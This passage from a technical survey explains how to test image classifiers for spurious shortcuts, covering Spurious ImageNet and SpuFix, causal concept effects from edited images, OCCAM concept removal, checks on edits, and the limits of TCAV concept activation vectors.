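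In *MiMu*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared the strength of two shortcuts, backgrounds and added watermarks. They trained transformers on nine broad ImageNet classes with one or both shortcuts as extra cues, then tested them on images where those cues no longer matched the class. Training with backgrounds gave the worst results, training with watermarks gave the best, and training with both fell in between. They conclude that removing a weak shortcut, here the watermark, could make a network rely more on a strong one. After any repair, the tester should therefore repeat the tests for all known shortcuts.

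### Photos of the cue without the object

Tests that paste text onto images can't fully rule out an effect of the pasting itself. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem by collecting real photos that contain a cue without the object, such as a bird feeder without a hummingbird. They call a cue harmful if it is enough on its own to make the network predict the object's class.

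They looked for such cues in a robust ResNet50, one trained to withstand small deliberate changes to the pixels. For each class, they multiplied the activations before the logits by the class's weights, and used principal component analysis to find the directions in which these products vary most across the class's training photos. The class's logit is then a constant plus one contribution from each component:

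$$f_k(x) = c_k + \sum_l \alpha_l(x)$$

A researcher looked at ten components per class and marked those that mainly showed something other than the object. Each component was illustrated by a synthetic picture and the five training photos with the largest contributions. For "hummingbird", one component responded to bird feeders. The review took about 13 hours for all 1,000 classes. After a second person's check, 322 cues in 233 classes remained.

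Spurious ImageNet covers 100 of these cues, each from a different class, with 75 photos per cue. Its score for a class is an AUROC that compares the class probability on the 75 cue-only photos with the probability on ImageNet's validation photos of the class. Unlike in an insertion test, the best score is 1, which means that the network gives every real hummingbird a higher hummingbird probability than any bird feeder. The table shows the mean score over the 100 classes, before and after a repair called SpuFix.

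| Network | Training data | Mean AUROC | With SpuFix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet50 | ImageNet | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet21k, then ImageNet | 0.910 | 0.913 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet21k | 0.943 | 0.943 |

ConvNeXt-L is a large convolutional network, and ImageNet21k is a bigger version of ImageNet with roughly 21,000 classes. BEiTv2-L, a transformer also trained on ImageNet21k, had the highest score in the full comparison, 0.951.

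ImageNet21k probably helps partly because of its list of classes. It has separate classes for flags and bird feeders, so a network can label a photo of a flag correctly instead of choosing "flagpole". The flag may still raise the flagpole logit, but the flag logit can rise more, and softmax then gives flagpole a low probability. Further training on the usual 1,000 classes removes these separate classes, and ConvNeXt-L's score falls from 0.943 to 0.910.

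### High scores with wrong predictions

A network can have an AUROC near 1 and still misclassify the cue-only photos. If it gives every photo of a quill a quill probability of 0.99 and every photo of handwriting 0.90, the AUROC is 1, but the network classifies all the handwriting as quills. Neuhaus and colleagues found that the ConvNeXt-L trained on ImageNet21k and then ImageNet had an AUROC of 0.93 for "quill" but classified more than 70% of the handwriting photos as quills. For "puck", its AUROC was 0.69, and it classified all 75 photos of ice hockey without a visible puck as pucks.

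The share of cue-only photos that the network assigns to the class is therefore at least as informative as the AUROC, and easier to explain. It also doesn't depend on the class's validation photos, which can lower the AUROC if the object is hard to see in them. For example, pucks are often tiny in ImageNet's photos, and cropping sometimes removes them.

Neither number estimates how often bird feeders cause a network to misclassify photos in general. Neuhaus and colleagues ranked the 9 million photos in OpenImages by how much the cue's component contributed to the logit in their robust network, then kept only photos that at least two of four classifiers, including that network, had assigned to the wrong class. So if 2% of all bird-feeder photos met this condition, the benchmark would contain only photos like that 2%.

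The selection could also put the four classifiers at a disadvantage against other networks. The effect seems to be small. ConvNeXt-B, one of the four, scored 0.802, and the larger ConvNeXt-L, which was not used to select the photos, scored 0.803 with the same training data. The robust ResNet50 used in the selection scored 0.630, and another group's robust ResNet50 scored 0.651. But networks of similar design make similar errors, so the benchmark may still be easier for networks that differ from all four.

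A small check used photos collected without any automatic filter, ten each for "hummingbird", "gondola" and "flagpole". The robust ResNet50 misclassified 21 of the 30, so the errors for these three cues aren't a result of automatic filtering. Similar checks on the other 97 cues would show how typical these three are.

Real photos also make it harder to tell which part of the image caused an error. Many of the photos first found for "hummingbird" showed red flowers instead of feeders, and a photo of a feeder may contain flowers too. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) reports a similar problem with CounterAnimals, a benchmark of animal photos with usual and unusual backgrounds, such as polar bears on snow and on grass. The CounterAnimals paper attributed CLIP's loss of accuracy mainly to the backgrounds, but the later study traced it to differences in viewpoint and scale and to confusion between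 similar species.

### Subtracting the cue's contribution

SpuFix uses the same division of the logit into components. For each class, it subtracts the contributions of the components marked as spurious, but only when they are positive:

$$f_k^{\text{SpuFix}}(x) = f_k(x) - \sum_{l \in S_k} \max(\alpha_l(x),\, 0)$$

Here *S*ₖ is the set of spurious components for class *k*. A bird feeder can then no longer raise the hummingbird logit through the bird-feeder component, although it may still raise it through other components. To apply the repair to another network, SpuFix finds the direction in that network's last layer that varies most closely with the original component across the class's training photos. This requires no retraining or new labels.

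In the robust ResNet50, the mean score rose from 0.630 to 0.763, while ordinary accuracy fell from 57.4% to 56.8%. The score for "bookshop", whose cue is a storefront, rose from 0.332 to 0.932. Before the repair, the network assigned a higher bookshop probability to a storefront without a bookshop than to a real bookshop in about two out of three pairs. In most other networks, the mean score rose much less, often by between 0.003 and 0.02, and accuracy almost didn't change.

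Part of the robust network's large gain comes from the benchmark's design, because SpuFix subtracts the same quantity that was used to rank the benchmark's photos. The 30 unfiltered photos are a fairer test, and SpuFix also reduced the wrong predictions on them, from 21 to 7. For flagpoles, wrong predictions fell from 7 to 0.

### Newer models

Scores on these two benchmarks for models from 2025 and 2026 are hard to find. The closest recent evidence is in *SwordBench* (May 2026), which writes English class names on photos. It tests small classifiers that take their input from one of three frozen networks: CLIP and the newer SigLIP 2, both trained on images and captions, and DINOv2, trained on images alone.

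| Photo and added word | CLIP | SigLIP 2 | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat with "husky" | −42 | −16 | 0 |
| Goldfish with "church" | −24 | −12 | 0 |

The table shows changes in accuracy in percentage points, on 50 photos per class. These numbers aren't comparable with ResNet-50's loss of 26.7 points, because the classifiers were deliberately taught this shortcut and only the most damaging pairs were kept. The results show that the classifier using DINOv2 didn't depend on the words in these two tests, despite having the same opportunity to learn the shortcut.

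The suggested reason is that DINOv2 never learned to connect images with text. That may explain why English words don't affect it, but training on images alone doesn't protect a network from watermarks in general. The MoCo v3 network in ImageNet-W learned its features from images without captions or labels, and its Carton Gap of 44 was higher than an ordinary ResNet-50's. A network can respond to a factory watermark as a visual pattern without reading it as text.

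The training method does seem to matter, though. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) compared three transformers with the same architecture but different training, and scored how much each relied on parts of the image outside the marked object. The one trained with DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, relied on them least.

Many current models answer questions about images in words and have no fixed list of classes, so a tester can't record a carton logit but can still count answers. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) gives such models multiple-choice questions with four options. In one version, it warns the models that the image may contain spurious features and tells them to describe those features, then answer without using them. A tester could use the same format for an insertion test by including "carton" among the options and asking the same question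 about each photo with and without the watermark.

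## Estimating the causal effect of concepts that need image editing

Software can paste a watermark onto any photo, but changing a dog's fur colour or moving the dog to a beach requires redrawing part of the picture. To test such a concept, the tester needs a version of each photo with the concept changed, such as the same dog with dark fur. Generative models can now produce these versions, often so convincingly that their mistakes are easy to overlook.

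### The causal concept effect

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, defined the quantity that such edits should estimate. For a class output *f* and a concept *C* that is either present (1) or absent (0), the causal concept effect is

$$\text{CaCE}(C, f) = E_g[f(I) \mid do(C=1)] - E_g[f(I) \mid do(C=0)]$$

Here *I* is an image, *g* is the process that produces the images, and *E* is the average over them. *do*(*C* = 1) means switching the concept on in every image and leaving everything else unchanged. An ordinary average over images with *C* = 1 uses only images that already have the concept and whatever usually accompanies it.

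Suppose a network classifies photos as cats or dogs, and the concept is dark fur. Two photos show dark cats and two show light dogs. The table gives invented cat probabilities for the dark-fur and light-fur versions of each photo, with the original in bold.

| Photo | With dark fur | With light fur | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat 1 | **0.90** | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Cat 2 | **0.80** | 0.70 | 0.10 |
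| Dog 1 | 0.30 | **0.10** | 0.20 |
| Dog 2 | 0.20 | **0.20** | 0.00 |
| Mean | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.10 |

The causal concept effect is 0.10. With only the four original images, a tester would compare a mean output of 0.85 for dark fur with 0.15 for light fur. That difference of 0.70 comes mostly from differences between the animals other than fur color.

The effect depends on *g*. For example, pasting the same cut-out car into every street photo may change the output by a different amount than real cars do. The definition also assumes that a concept can change on its own. Goyal and colleagues note that this may fail when concepts exclude each other. For example, turning a sunny beach photo into a night scene also removes the sunshine.

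### The coloured bars

To show why the distinction matters, Goyal and colleagues made images that each contain one bar and trained a small network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. The bars were red or green. In one dataset, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green, so colour was a good but imperfect cue to orientation.

With enough training data, the network learned to ignore colour. Changing a bar's colour never changed the network's prediction, and the causal concept effect was zero. Yet the TCAV score for colour was 1.0, the highest possible value. TCAV scores are calculated from a concept's direction in the network's internal activations. Goyal and colleagues think the correlation between colour and class probably caused the misleading score.

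The network did use colour when the correlation was stronger. With 99% of horizontal bars red and 99% of vertical bars green, the causal concept effect was 0.58. The TCAV score was again 1.00, so it didn't distinguish this network from the one that ignored colour.

### Edits from a generative model

Bars are easy to recolour exactly. For real photos, Goyal and colleagues proposed learning the edit with a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers and a decoder turns such a list back into an image. Theirs also takes the class and the concept as inputs, so a user can switch the concept and keep the rest of the image.

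They tried two estimates. One decodes a random list of numbers twice, with the concept on and off, and compares the two generated images. The other encodes a real image, decodes it with the concept switched, and compares the result with the original. On the images of bars, they could check both estimates against the true effect.

| Horizontal bars that are red | Vertical bars that are red | True effect | Two generated images | Original and generated image | Difference without editing |
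|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| 98% | 2% | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.97 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.69 |

Comparing two generated images gave estimates within 0.05 of the true effect every time. Comparing an original image with a generated one missed about half of the effect in two cases and nearly all of it in another. That comparison measures the change of colour together with any details the decoder failed to reproduce. Decoding the same image twice, once with its own concept label and once with the other label, would avoid this.

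A more serious weakness is that the generator learns from photos in which concepts occur together. If most bicycles in its training photos stand near cars, it may draw a car whenever it draws a bicycle. To a first approximation, the tester then measures

$$\text{measured effect} \approx e_C + \sum_j \delta_j\, e_j$$

where *e*_C is the effect of the intended concept, δⱼ is the change that the edit makes to another concept *j*, and *e*ⱼ is the effect of that concept. Suppose a network ignores bicycles, but a car raises one of its logits by 2. If the generator adds a car to 80% of the images in which it draws a bicycle, the bicycle will seem to have an effect of 1.6.

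Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) measured this leakage in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*. Their generator draws skin lesions and has a separate setting for each of seven features on a melanoma checklist. They used a second network to score these features in the generated images. Turning up the pigmentation setting raised the pigmentation score by 3.2 standard deviations, but it raised the score for a different feature, a blue-whitish veil, by 7.2.

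Goyal and colleagues acknowledged this weakness and proposed two diagnostic tests. The first uses the class itself as the concept, which should have a large effect. On coloured digits, the average effect was 0.152 out of a maximum of 0.2. The second adds a meaningless concept at random to half the images, which should have no effect, and the estimate was 0.003. Passing the second test is only mildly reassuring, because a random concept doesn't correlate with anything and so gives the generator no correlation to copy.

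A harder test is whether the method recovers a known answer. Rahman and colleagues trained 16 classifiers to detect one feature each, using pairs of images that differed in that feature and were closely matched on the other six. The edits identified the right feature for all 16, while TCAV did so for 11. An earlier attempt had failed because the training images weren't matched. A classifier meant to detect the veil was trained on groups of images that differed by 0.33 standard deviations in the veil and 1.22 in blood-vessel patterns. The success with matched images makes the method more credible for those features, but the classifiers and the generator's settings both relied on labels from the same network. For three of the four features, the result held with labels from the second network. The fourth had too few matched pairs to test.

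### Changing fur colour gradually

Newer image editors follow written instructions, so nobody has to train a generator for each concept. Penzel and Denzler (2025), in *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, used such an editor to change one photo in many small steps. The editor builds a picture by repeatedly predicting and removing noise. At each step it makes one prediction with the instruction (*e*_c) and one without it (*e*₀), then combines them as

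$$e = e_0 + s\,(e_c - e_0)$$

Increasing *s* makes the editor follow the instruction more closely. With the instruction "change the fur color to black", a light dog gradually becomes dark as *s* increases over 92 values from 1.05 to 14.7.

Penzel and Denzler summarise the network's response with the expected property gradient magnitude:

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{X}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{X}} \left|\nabla_x f(I_x)\right|$$

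Here 𝒳 is the set of edit strengths, *I*ₓ is the image at strength *x*, and the gradient is the change in output per step, estimated from neighbouring images. A score of 0.01 means the probability changes by an average of one percentage point per step. With only two images, one with the concept and one without, the score is the absolute difference between their outputs. The score therefore extends the causal concept effect to gradual changes in a single photo, but discards the effect's sign.

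Checking the intermediate steps of an edit can reveal effects that a comparison of only the first and last images would miss. For example, when an edit turns brown hair grey and then white, an age classifier may predict "young", then "old", then "young" again, since some young people dye their hair white.

To test the method, Penzel and Denzler trained three networks to tell cats from dogs. They trained one on ordinary photos, one on only dark cats and light dogs, and one on only light cats and dark dogs. The network trained on dark cats and light dogs correctly classified 93.9% of test photos with the same pattern and 45.8% of those with the opposite pattern. The table gives the scores for edits to one photo of a dog.

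| Training photos | Fur colour score | Prediction changed? | Background score | Prediction changed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0099 | no | 0.00060 | no |
| Dark cats, light dogs | 0.0109 | yes | 0.00006 | no |
| Light cats, dark dogs | 0.0110 | yes | 0.00013 | no |

All six scores were statistically significant. Penzel and Denzler tested each score by shuffling the order of the outputs 10,000 times and recomputing the score each time. They called a score significant if fewer than 1% of the shuffled scores were at least as extreme as the real one.

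### Magnitude, significance and decision

The fur scores of the unbiased and biased networks differ by only about 10%, although the networks behaved very differently. This is partly because the score counts movement in both directions. Over 91 steps, the biased network's score of 0.0109 means a total movement of about 0.99, enough to take the cat probability from 0 to 1. The unbiased network's score of 0.0099 means a total of about 0.90, but its cat probability never crossed 0.5, so it must have moved both up and down. The difference between the first and last outputs would have separated the networks much better.

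The shuffle test can't separate them either, because its p-value doesn't depend on the size of the effect. If the probability rises steadily by 0.01 per step, the score is 0.01. Shuffling puts images from opposite ends of the series next to each other, which raises the score to about 0.16, so the real order is extreme because it is so smooth. Dividing every output by 1,000 would divide all the scores by 1,000 and leave the p-value unchanged, which is why a background score of 0.00006 can be significant. The test shows that the output changed in an orderly way as the edit grew stronger, not that the change matters.

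Checking whether the prediction changes is also a crude way to measure dependence, because a photo with a cat probability of 0.49 is classified as a cat after a rise of only 0.02. The tester should therefore report the starting output, the total change with its sign, and the edit strength at which the prediction changes, if it does.

One photo is also very little evidence. Penzel and Denzler repeated the test by darkening ten light dogs and lightening ten dark cats, and computed the score from the average output at each step. For the dogs, the score was 0.0060 for the unbiased network and 0.0086 and 0.0089 for the biased ones. For the cats, it was 0.0064 for the unbiased network and 0.0121 and 0.0108 for the biased ones. The larger gap may mean that averaging cancelled some of the fluctuations in the output. Equal increases in *s* also don't darken every coat equally.

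The effect of a concept can vary greatly between photos. In another experiment, Penzel and Denzler turned a young person's hair grey and tested networks that classify faces as young or old. They tested one of these, a DenseNet-121 pretrained on ImageNet, at 101 points during further training, and the grey hair changed its prediction at 86 of them. For a second person, who wore visible make-up, hair colour hardly affected any of the networks. Penzel and Denzler suggest that make-up, which correlates with the "young" label, may have mattered more.

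### Patches on skin lesions

Some concepts in medical images can be edited without a generative model. In one collection of skin photos, researchers had put large colourful patches next to children's harmless moles. Penzel and Denzler trained four network designs to tell harmless moles from melanomas, using training sets where either half or none of the mole photos had patches. They then gradually blended patches into ten melanoma photos, using five different patches per photo.

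The networks trained with patches had scores between 0.0021 and 0.0053. Those trained without them had scores of 0.0006 or less, so the response can't come just from covering part of the photo. In three of the four designs, the patches on average changed the biased network's answer from melanoma to harmless, the dangerous direction. The exception was the vision transformer, which also had the lowest score of the four biased networks.

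The biased ResNet18 changed its prediction at a score of 0.0053, while the unbiased pet network kept the same prediction at about twice that score. Scores from different edits aren't comparable, because making the same edit in twice as many steps roughly halves the score.

### Removing a concept

The opposite approach is to remove a concept from photos where it occurs naturally. *OCCAM* (Russo, Giordano and colleagues, 2026) automated this in four steps.

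1. A language model that accepts images lists the concepts it finds in a photo, such as "beak" or "feathers".
2. A segmentation model marks the pixels that belong to each concept.
3. An inpainting model, which fills holes in pictures, replaces those pixels with plausible surroundings.
4. The classifier scores the edited photo, and the drop in its original class's score is the concept's contribution.

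The method needs only the classifier's outputs and no fixed list of concepts. On 15,380 photos, removing a concept lowered ResNet50's confidence by 47% on average, compared with 44% for concepts marked by CE-FAM, an earlier method that uses the network's internals. Removing the most influential concept in each photo lowered confidence by 94%, compared with 84% for CE-FAM.

These numbers don't show that the classifier uses shortcuts, because the concepts include the object itself. For one class of parrots, "parrot", "macaw" and "plumage" had large effects, while "beak" and "eye" had small ones. The first three probably cover most of the bird, while the other two probably cover only a few pixels. The average also counts every rise in confidence as zero. If an irrelevant edit lowered confidence by 10% in half the photos and raised it by 10% in the other half, the average drop would be 5% rather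 than zero.

Russo and colleagues adjusted for size when they ranked concepts for models that match images with text. Removing the top three concepts lowered the accuracy of one version of CLIP from 69% to 7%. They do not report the effect of removing random areas of the same size, so it is unclear how much of this loss would occur after removing any area that large.

Adding and removing a concept can give different answers for the same network, as with the invented network that responded to watermarks on goldfish photos but not on cartons in full view. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about a car that remains recognisable by its tyres and windscreen after an edit removes its headlights. Removal better tests whether a network uses a concept on ordinary images, while addition better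 tests whether the concept can cause errors elsewhere. The causal concept effect averages over both kinds of edit, so it helps to report the two averages separately.

### Checking the edits

A flawed edit can make any of these estimates wrong. The tester should check whether the edit changed only the concept, whether it left artifacts, and whether an unrelated edit of the same size also changes the output.

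An image edit can change more than the concept being tested. When Penzel and Denzler prompted their image editor to change the background and keep the fur colour, it sometimes changed the animal more than the background, and once replaced the animal. They had to use ordinary image processing instead to adjust the brightness near the edges. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) reports that a single edit with one older method changed hair colour, gender and make-up at once.

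Automatic checks catch only some of this. Ding and colleagues accept an edit if it changed more than 10% of the pixels inside the target area and fewer than 30% of those outside. If the target covers a tenth of the photo, an edit could pass after changing just over 1% of the photo's pixels inside the target and nearly 27% outside it. A person should also look at a random sample of the edits. Even if all 50 edits in a sample are sound, the share of faulty edits overall could still be almost 6% at 95% confidence.

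An edit can leave traces of the concept or of the editing tool. In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019), a standard network still classified 26% of birds correctly after blurring and 13% after grey filling. Inpainting removed more of the evidence, but it can leave a shadow without its object. It also works poorly on large holes, so *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk* (2018) removed only objects smaller than 30% of the image. Inpainting has improved since then, but OCCAM's main comparison excluded only areas covering 99% or more of the image, so some of its edits must have replaced most of the photo.

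Russo and colleagues checked for artefacts with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the overall statistics of two sets of images. The distances between edited and original photos were small, 0.76 and 1.20 on two datasets. This is good evidence that most of the edits don't share a fault, but a set of photos can have normal statistics even if some contain obvious smears.

**Does an unrelated edit of equal size change the output?** In *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026) paired every erased lesion with a control edit, using the same tool to fill an area of the same shape elsewhere in the image. For a classifier, the tester can subtract the output for one edited image from the output for the other, as with the Chinese and Latin text. In *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026), filling an object-sized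 piece of background changed the log-odds of two models' answers by 0.32 to 0.41, compared with 2.8 to 3.8 for erasing the object in question, so editing itself explains only a small part of the effect in that study.

A change of fur colour needs a different control, such as recolouring the sofa by the same amount. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, recommends using the same operation for the control as for the test, so if the test replaces a forest with a beach, the control should replace the forest with another forest.

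A further control is to test networks that can't have learned the concept's link to the class. Rahman and colleagues trained 18 classifiers on melanoma labels shuffled among the images. Of the tests on these classifiers, 13% showed a significant positive effect, and 11 of the 18 classifiers responded more to pigmentation than to any of the other three features compared. Their average response to pigmentation was 0.23 standard deviations of their ordinary outputs. Six classifiers trained on the correct labels averaged 1.01, so the size of the effect distinguished the two groups far better than its significance did.

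## Testing with concept directions inside the network

Every edited picture needs checking, and some concepts are hard to edit. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), which needs only example pictures of the concept. TCAV moves the activations in one of the network's layers slightly in a direction that represents the concept. The result is unreliable if the direction represents the concept poorly, and later work has found several ways this can happen.

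### From example pictures to a score

To test whether the carton output depends on watermarks, the tester follows six steps.

1. Collect pictures with the concept, such as 50 watermarked photos, and a set of random pictures.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations at one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. Its boundary is flat, and the concept activation vector (CAV) is the direction at right angles to it, pointing towards the watermarked side.
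4. For each photo of a carton, compute how fast the carton logit rises as the activations move along the CAV.
5. Report the share of photos for which this rate is positive. This is the TCAV score.
6. Repeat with new random pictures, and compare the scores with those of CAVs trained on random data alone.

The rate in step 4 is a directional derivative. If *a*(*x*) is the layer's activations for image *x*, *h* is the rest of the network up to the class logit, and *v* is the CAV, then

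$$S(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h(a(x) + \epsilon v) - h(a(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h(a(x)) \cdot v$$

Kim and colleagues found high TCAV scores for red in fire engines, stripes in zebras, and a "female" concept in aprons. Their closest test to a watermark used photos of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a word written at the bottom. They trained four networks, varying how often the word matched the object, and used each network's accuracy on photos without words to estimate how much it relied on them. For cabs, all four networks relied mainly on the picture. For cucumbers, what they relied on varied. The TCAV scores followed the same pattern. This is encouraging, but the comparison covers only four networks and two classes.

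For step 6, Kim and colleagues typically retrain the CAV 500 times with new random pictures and test whether the scores average 0.5. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) compares the scores with those of CAVs that separate one random set from another. The scores of these random CAVs often average close to 0.5.

Both tests are easier to pass than they look, because every run reuses the same concept pictures. If the "concept" is just 50 random photos, their mean activations will differ a little from the average photo's by chance, and that difference will affect every CAV. In the simplest case, the CAV is the difference between the two sets' means, the random sets also have 50 photos each, and the CAV affects the class score in the same way for all the class's images. The fake concept's average score is then equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and with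 500 runs it would differ significantly from 0.5 about 90% of the time. A better control is to make a few dozen fake concepts, give each its own full series of runs, and check whether the real concept's average score lies outside their range.

### A score that ignores size

The TCAV score counts only the sign of each derivative. The table gives invented derivatives for the images of four classes.

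| Derivatives | TCAV score | Mean derivative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 on every image | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| 5 on 49% of images, −0.001 on the rest | 0.49 | 2.45 |
| 0 on every image | 0.00 | 0 |
| −5 on every image | 0.00 | −5 |

The first class gets the highest possible score for an effect that may be too small to matter. The second gets a score that most readers would interpret as "no consistent influence", although the concept has a large effect on half of its images. The last two classes have the same score, but the concept has no effect on one and a strong negative effect on the other. Kim and colleagues point out that a tester could use a measure that includes the size of the derivatives. At a minimum, a report of the score should include the mean and a histogram of the derivatives.

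TCAV on raw logits also has the problem with logits that rise together, and using the log-odds again removes it.

### A small step and a whole watermark

A derivative describes the effect of an extremely small change in the activations, but adding a watermark changes them by a large amount. In the invented network from the first section, the logit is the larger of 8*b* (box features) and 7*m* (the watermark). Adding a whole watermark to a photo of a half-hidden carton raises the logit from 4 to 7, but raising *m* slightly from 0 leaves it at 4. The derivative is therefore 0 on every such photo, and so is the TCAV score.

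If the tester had used watermarked photos of half-hidden cartons, the derivative would have been 7 and the score 1.0. The choice of images can therefore reverse the result. Kim and colleagues use all images of the class, while *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) defines the score over images that contain the concept.

The opposite error can occur too. If a watermark's contribution to a logit rises steeply but stops at 0.1, the derivative is large and the whole effect small. If a watermark changes the activations of a photo by Δ, the full change in the logit is

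$$h(a + \Delta) - h(a) = \int_0^1 \nabla h(a + t\Delta) \cdot \Delta \; dt$$

TCAV uses only the slope at the start of this path (*t* = 0), and it uses one direction for all photos instead of each photo's own Δ. If software can paste the concept into a photo, the tester can compute the left-hand side directly and doesn't need TCAV. TCAV is mainly useful for concepts such as stripes, where example pictures are easy to find but convincing edits are hard to make.

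If everything after the layer is linear, as with the last layer before the logits of a ResNet, the derivative is the same for every image and gives the whole change for a step of any length. The TCAV score of a single CAV can then only be 0 or 1, which is why Nicolson and colleagues leave out such layers. A tester interested in the size of the effect could instead report the derivative itself, which is more informative there than anywhere else in the network.

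### Fitting the direction

A linear classifier is trained to separate two sets of activations, and the best direction for separating them can differ from the direction in which the concept moves them. Suppose a layer has two activations. The first is the photo's brightness, plus 1 if there is a watermark, and the second is the brightness alone. Subtracting the second from the first detects the watermark perfectly, so the classifier's direction is (1, −1). But adding a watermark moves the activations along (1, 0).

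If a class logit equals the second activation, watermarks have no effect on it. But its derivative along the concept direction (1, −1) is negative for every image, so the TCAV result indicates that watermarks lower the logit.

Pahde and colleagues call such unrelated signals distractors. Their alternative, PatternCAV, finds the direction that best predicts the activations from the concept label, instead of the label from the activations. With labels for only "present" and "absent", it is the difference of means:

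$$v = \bar a_{\text{with}} - \bar a_{\text{without}}$$

In the example, this gives (1, 0) as long as both sets have the same average brightness.

To compare the methods against the true direction, Pahde and colleagues inserted timestamps into skin photos and recorded how each photo's activations changed. In all 13 convolutional layers of a VGG16, PatternCAV was closer to the true direction than the CAV from a support vector machine (SVM), the usual linear classifier. But the SVM was better at separating photos with and without timestamps. They got the same results with brightened X-rays of hands and with synthetic birds. A classifier is therefore still the better choice for detecting a concept in an image.

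Their evidence that PatternCAV improves TCAV scores is less clear. They trained networks on ten classes of synthetic birds, each defined by one body part, so the networks had to use that part. They then measured how far the TCAV score was from 0.5. PatternCAV reached the maximum distance in all three networks, while directions found by classifiers reached it only in ResNet18. But a score of 0 is as far from 0.5 as a score of 1, so a direction that pointed the wrong way could also reach the maximum. And if only linear steps followed the tested layer of ResNet18, any direction would have reached it.

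In a better test, Pahde and colleagues used the directions to repair networks, retraining them with a penalty on sensitivity along the CAV for the timestamp. In VGG16, the timestamp's share of the relevance in heat maps fell from 62% to 26% with PatternCAV, and to 54% at best with classifier-based CAVs. In ResNet18, the share hardly changed with any method (from 30% to 28% or 29%). PatternCAV raised ResNet18's accuracy on photos with timestamps from 54% to 73%, but lowered its accuracy on clean photos from 84% to 76%.

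*FastCAV* (2025) presents a quicker replacement for the SVM and uses it to follow concepts through the layers of a ResNet50 during training. It subtracts the mean of all the pictures, with and without the concept, from the mean of the concept pictures. If there are *n*₁ pictures with the concept and *n*₀ without it, then

$$\bar a_{\text{with}} - \bar a_{\text{all}} = \frac{n_0}{n_0 + n_1}\,(\bar a_{\text{with}} - \bar a_{\text{without}})$$

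This is PatternCAV multiplied by a positive constant, so the two always give the same TCAV score. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2026) reports an average speed-up of about 46-fold over training a classifier.

Neither version removes differences between the two sets that are unrelated to the concept. If most of the watermarked photos show cartons and the random ones don't, the difference of means points partly towards cartons. Pasting watermarks onto half of a random set of photos avoids this. Kim and colleagues also describe relative CAVs, which separate one concept from another instead of from random pictures. If one set contains Chinese text and the other contains Latin text, the resulting direction controls for the presence of text.

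### Layers that disagree

TCAV gives a separate score for each layer, and the scores can contradict each other, even though a watermark has only one effect on the carton logit. Nicolson and colleagues tested this with Elements, a set of synthetic images that each contain four coloured, textured shapes. For the class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" had a positive influence at one layer and a negative influence at the next. Linear classifiers could detect the shapes with over 93% accuracy at every layer tested, so poor representation of the concept doesn't explain the contradiction. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, stripes seemed not to matter for tigers and leopards at earlier layers but had a positive influence at a later one.

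They also proved that directions in two layers can almost never have the same effect on every image. For example, a common step between layers, called a ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose a concept lowers an activation by 1 before this step. The ReLU's output falls by 1 if the activation was 3, falls by 0.2 if it was 0.2, and doesn't change if it was already negative, so no single shift after the ReLU can reproduce all three changes.

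The chain rule of calculus explains the contradictory scores. Suppose the tester took a small step along the concept direction in the earlier layer, computed the resulting change in the later layer separately for each image, and used that change as the later layer's direction. The derivatives in the two layers would then be identical. The actual derivatives differ because the tester fits one direction for each layer and uses it for all images.

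To measure how common this is, Nicolson and colleagues scored each pair of concept and class from 0 (half the layers on each side of the random score) to 1 (all on the same side). The average was 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for ResNet-50. The layers split evenly for only 5.5% and 2.1% of the pairs, respectively, but 23% and 14% of the pairs scored 0.5 or less, meaning at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest. A tester who used a single layer could not detect this disagreement, so Nicolson and colleagues recommend testing several.

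### Related concepts and fixed positions

A CAV can also represent concepts other than the one it is labelled with. Nicolson and colleagues trained one network on images in which any shape could be red and another on images in which only triangles could be red. The CAVs for "red" and "triangle" pointed in more similar directions in the second network than in the first. In the second network, red also had a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", which isn't defined by colour. That network recognised all 2,374 test images with striped triangles, so the researchers conclude that it probably didn't use red and that the score is misleading.

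Perfect accuracy is weak evidence for this, because red could raise the logit of a triangle the network would have recognised anyway. Recolouring the triangles would settle the question, as recolouring the bars did in the previous section.

The choice of pictures without the concept also affects the results. In a test on skin lesions, Nicolson and colleagues used photos without any visible blood-vessel structures as the comparison set for both "regular" and "irregular" structures. The two CAVs were more similar to each other than to most other concepts, although the labels are opposites, probably because both partly represented "has visible structures". With random photos for comparison, the similarity disappeared, but the classifiers for the medical concepts were only 50 to 65% accurate. Nicolson and colleagues didn't trust the TCAV scores from either version.

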